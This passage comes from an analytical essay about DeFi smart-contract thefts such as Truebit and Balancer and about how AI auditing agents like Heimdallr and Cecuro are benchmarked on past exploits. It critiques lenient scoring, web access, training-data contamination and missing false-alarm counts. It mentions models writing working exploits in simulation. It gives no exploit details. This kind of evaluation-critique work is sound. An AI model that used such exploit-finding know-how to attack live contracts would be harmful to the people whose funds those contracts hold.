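The contract sold new Truebit tokens at a price set by a formula. CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* attributes the theft to an overflow in that calculation. An enormous order could produce a number too large to store, which wrapped around and made the price close to zero. The contract used a Solidity version earlier than 0.8, so it lacked the automatic overflow protection that EVMbench's answer key did not account for.

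Halborn describes the contract as closed-source. The blockchain held only its compiled instructions, without the names and comments that help explain what the programmer meant. Rekt found no published audits either. The only public warning it mentions is from 2021, when a developer known as Banteg criticised the contract's pricing formula.

Outsiders therefore had no source code to compare with Truebit's promises. They could still have studied the compiled instructions, as at least one attacker must have done. Tools can turn such instructions back into readable code, and Verichains used one with AI assistance to analyse the Cetus theft. Someone reading Truebit's code this way would not have needed a specification to object to a price that collapses when somebody places a very large order.

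Truebit's own developers presumably had the source and could have given it to a checker at any time in the five years the contract was running. Checkers improved a great deal over that period. A contract that passed a review when it was new may be worth checking again whenever a much stronger model appears, especially if nobody can change the code and it still holds money.

### Models run on the code as it stood before the loss

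Several groups have given AI agents contracts that attackers later exploited and checked whether the agents found the flaw. Hu, Chan and colleagues tested Heimdallr on the 20 largest losses since June 2025, a period that begins just after the Cetus theft (*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*). The security company Cecuro described a larger test in its press release, *Specialized AI Detects 92% of Real-World DeFi Exploits Worth $97M* (2026). Anthropic supported a project that asked models to exploit such contracts in simulation. The table also includes the thefts that Peng and colleagues collected alongside their test of EVMbench.

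| Test | Exploited contracts or thefts | What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimdallr | 20 largest losses since June 2025 | Name the right type or location of the flaw | 17 of 20 |
| Cecuro | 90, from October 2024 to early 2026 | Detect the flaw | 92% for its own agent, 34% for a general coding agent |
| Anthropic | Those from after the models' training data ended | Write a working exploit | Exploits worth $4.6 million in total |
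| Peng and colleagues | 22 from after mid-February 2026 | Detect the flaw | 30% to 65% for the five models compared |

Heimdallr's case studies include Balancer V2, but the scoring was lenient. A report counted if it gave either the right type of flaw or the right location. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Heimdallr also ran on in this test, judged this by comparing the report with published accounts of the theft. In Balancer's case, a code comment at the right location already identified rounding as the issue. An agent could get full credit for repeating the comment without recognizing that the effect could be worth over $100 million, which human reviewers had been unable to establish.

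Heimdallr could also search the web while it worked, and it is designed to supply the model with reports of flaws in related projects. By the time of the test, a search about Balancer could have returned a full explanation of the theft.

The paper's argument that the models had not seen the thefts in training is also weak. The reason given is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model used, came out after June 2025, but a later release makes it more likely that a model has seen the events. The conclusion may still be right for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic's project used March 2025 as that model's knowledge cutoff.

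The paper reports a detection rate of 86.7% for these 20 cases combined with 30 older ones. No whole number of successes out of 50 gives that percentage, although 26 out of 30 does. The paper compares this rate with 51.1% for Claude, from Anthropic's published results. Anthropic's models had to produce working exploits, which is much harder than naming a type of flaw, so the gap is weak evidence of which system is better at finding flaws.

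A detection rate also doesn't show how many false alarms came with it. The researchers did count false alarms on past audit contests, where Heimdallr with Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 78.9% of the bugs with a precision of 52.6%. Heimdallr's highest detection rate on the contests, 92.45%, came from a version without the final stage that removes doubtful reports, and that version had a precision of 23.2%.

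Both agents in Cecuro's comparison ran on the same model, GPT-5.1, according to Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026). The difference between 92% and 34% must therefore come from the software and instructions around the model, or from how Cecuro set up the weaker agent. Cecuro was testing its own system, so it had an interest in the result.

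The press release gives total losses of $228 million for the 90 contracts, but its title links the detected exploits to $97 million. If both figures measure the same thing, the seven or so contracts that the agent missed accounted for more than half the losses. A single theft the size of Balancer's could account for that gap.

### What hindsight adds to a test

A postmortem makes a flaw look easier to find than it was. Its writers trace the theft back to the faulty line, so they can leave out the thousands of lines that were fine. Certora could describe each of the two missing properties in a sentence because the theft had shown what they were. Before the theft, the same engineers had chosen two other properties that seemed important and were true.

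Asking a model now whether Balancer's code rounds in the right direction tells it what kind of flaw to look for. The hint about hooks in the infiniFi test and the seven properties added to SPECA helped in the same way. Even with a neutral prompt, a test favors the agent if every contract in it is known to contain a serious flaw, because the agent can't wrongly report a sound contract as flawed. A fairer test would mix in similar contracts that nobody has exploited and count every report on them.

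Training data collected after an exploit is a growing problem because explanations appear so quickly. BlockSec, Certora, Trail of Bits and OpenZeppelin published analyses of the Balancer theft within four days. Any model trained since then may have been trained on these analyses, and could recognise the code without reasoning about it.

Choosing a model whose training ended before the theft reduces but does not eliminate the chance that its training data described the flaw. Trail of Bits had reported the Balancer flaw in an audit four years before the theft, so an older model could also have been trained on that report. Researchers would have to search for earlier audit findings, warnings and similar thefts before treating a case as new.

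Choosing famous losses as test cases can distort results in either direction. Balancer's flaw survived reviews by several firms and four years of public scrutiny, so it was presumably harder to recognise as dangerous than most. But thefts involve only flaws that an outsider exploited for money, which excludes mismatches that just break a promise, such as the undisclosed powers that Cohney and colleagues found in token contracts. A list of thefts also omits flaws that an auditor or a model caught before release.

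A postmortem therefore can't establish that a model would have prevented the loss. That would require testing the model on the old code, with only the documents that existed at the time and no web access, and counting everything else it reported. For Balancer, the test would also have to show that the model recognised how serious the rounding was, since a report of "undetermined severity" had already failed to prevent the theft.

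Testing models on contracts whose flaws nobody yet knows avoids most of these problems. Anthropic's project also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts in simulation. The Heimdallr paper reports four vulnerabilities, since confirmed, in live projects that held $400 million. These vulnerabilities were previously unknown, so the model could not have remembered a postmortem of them.
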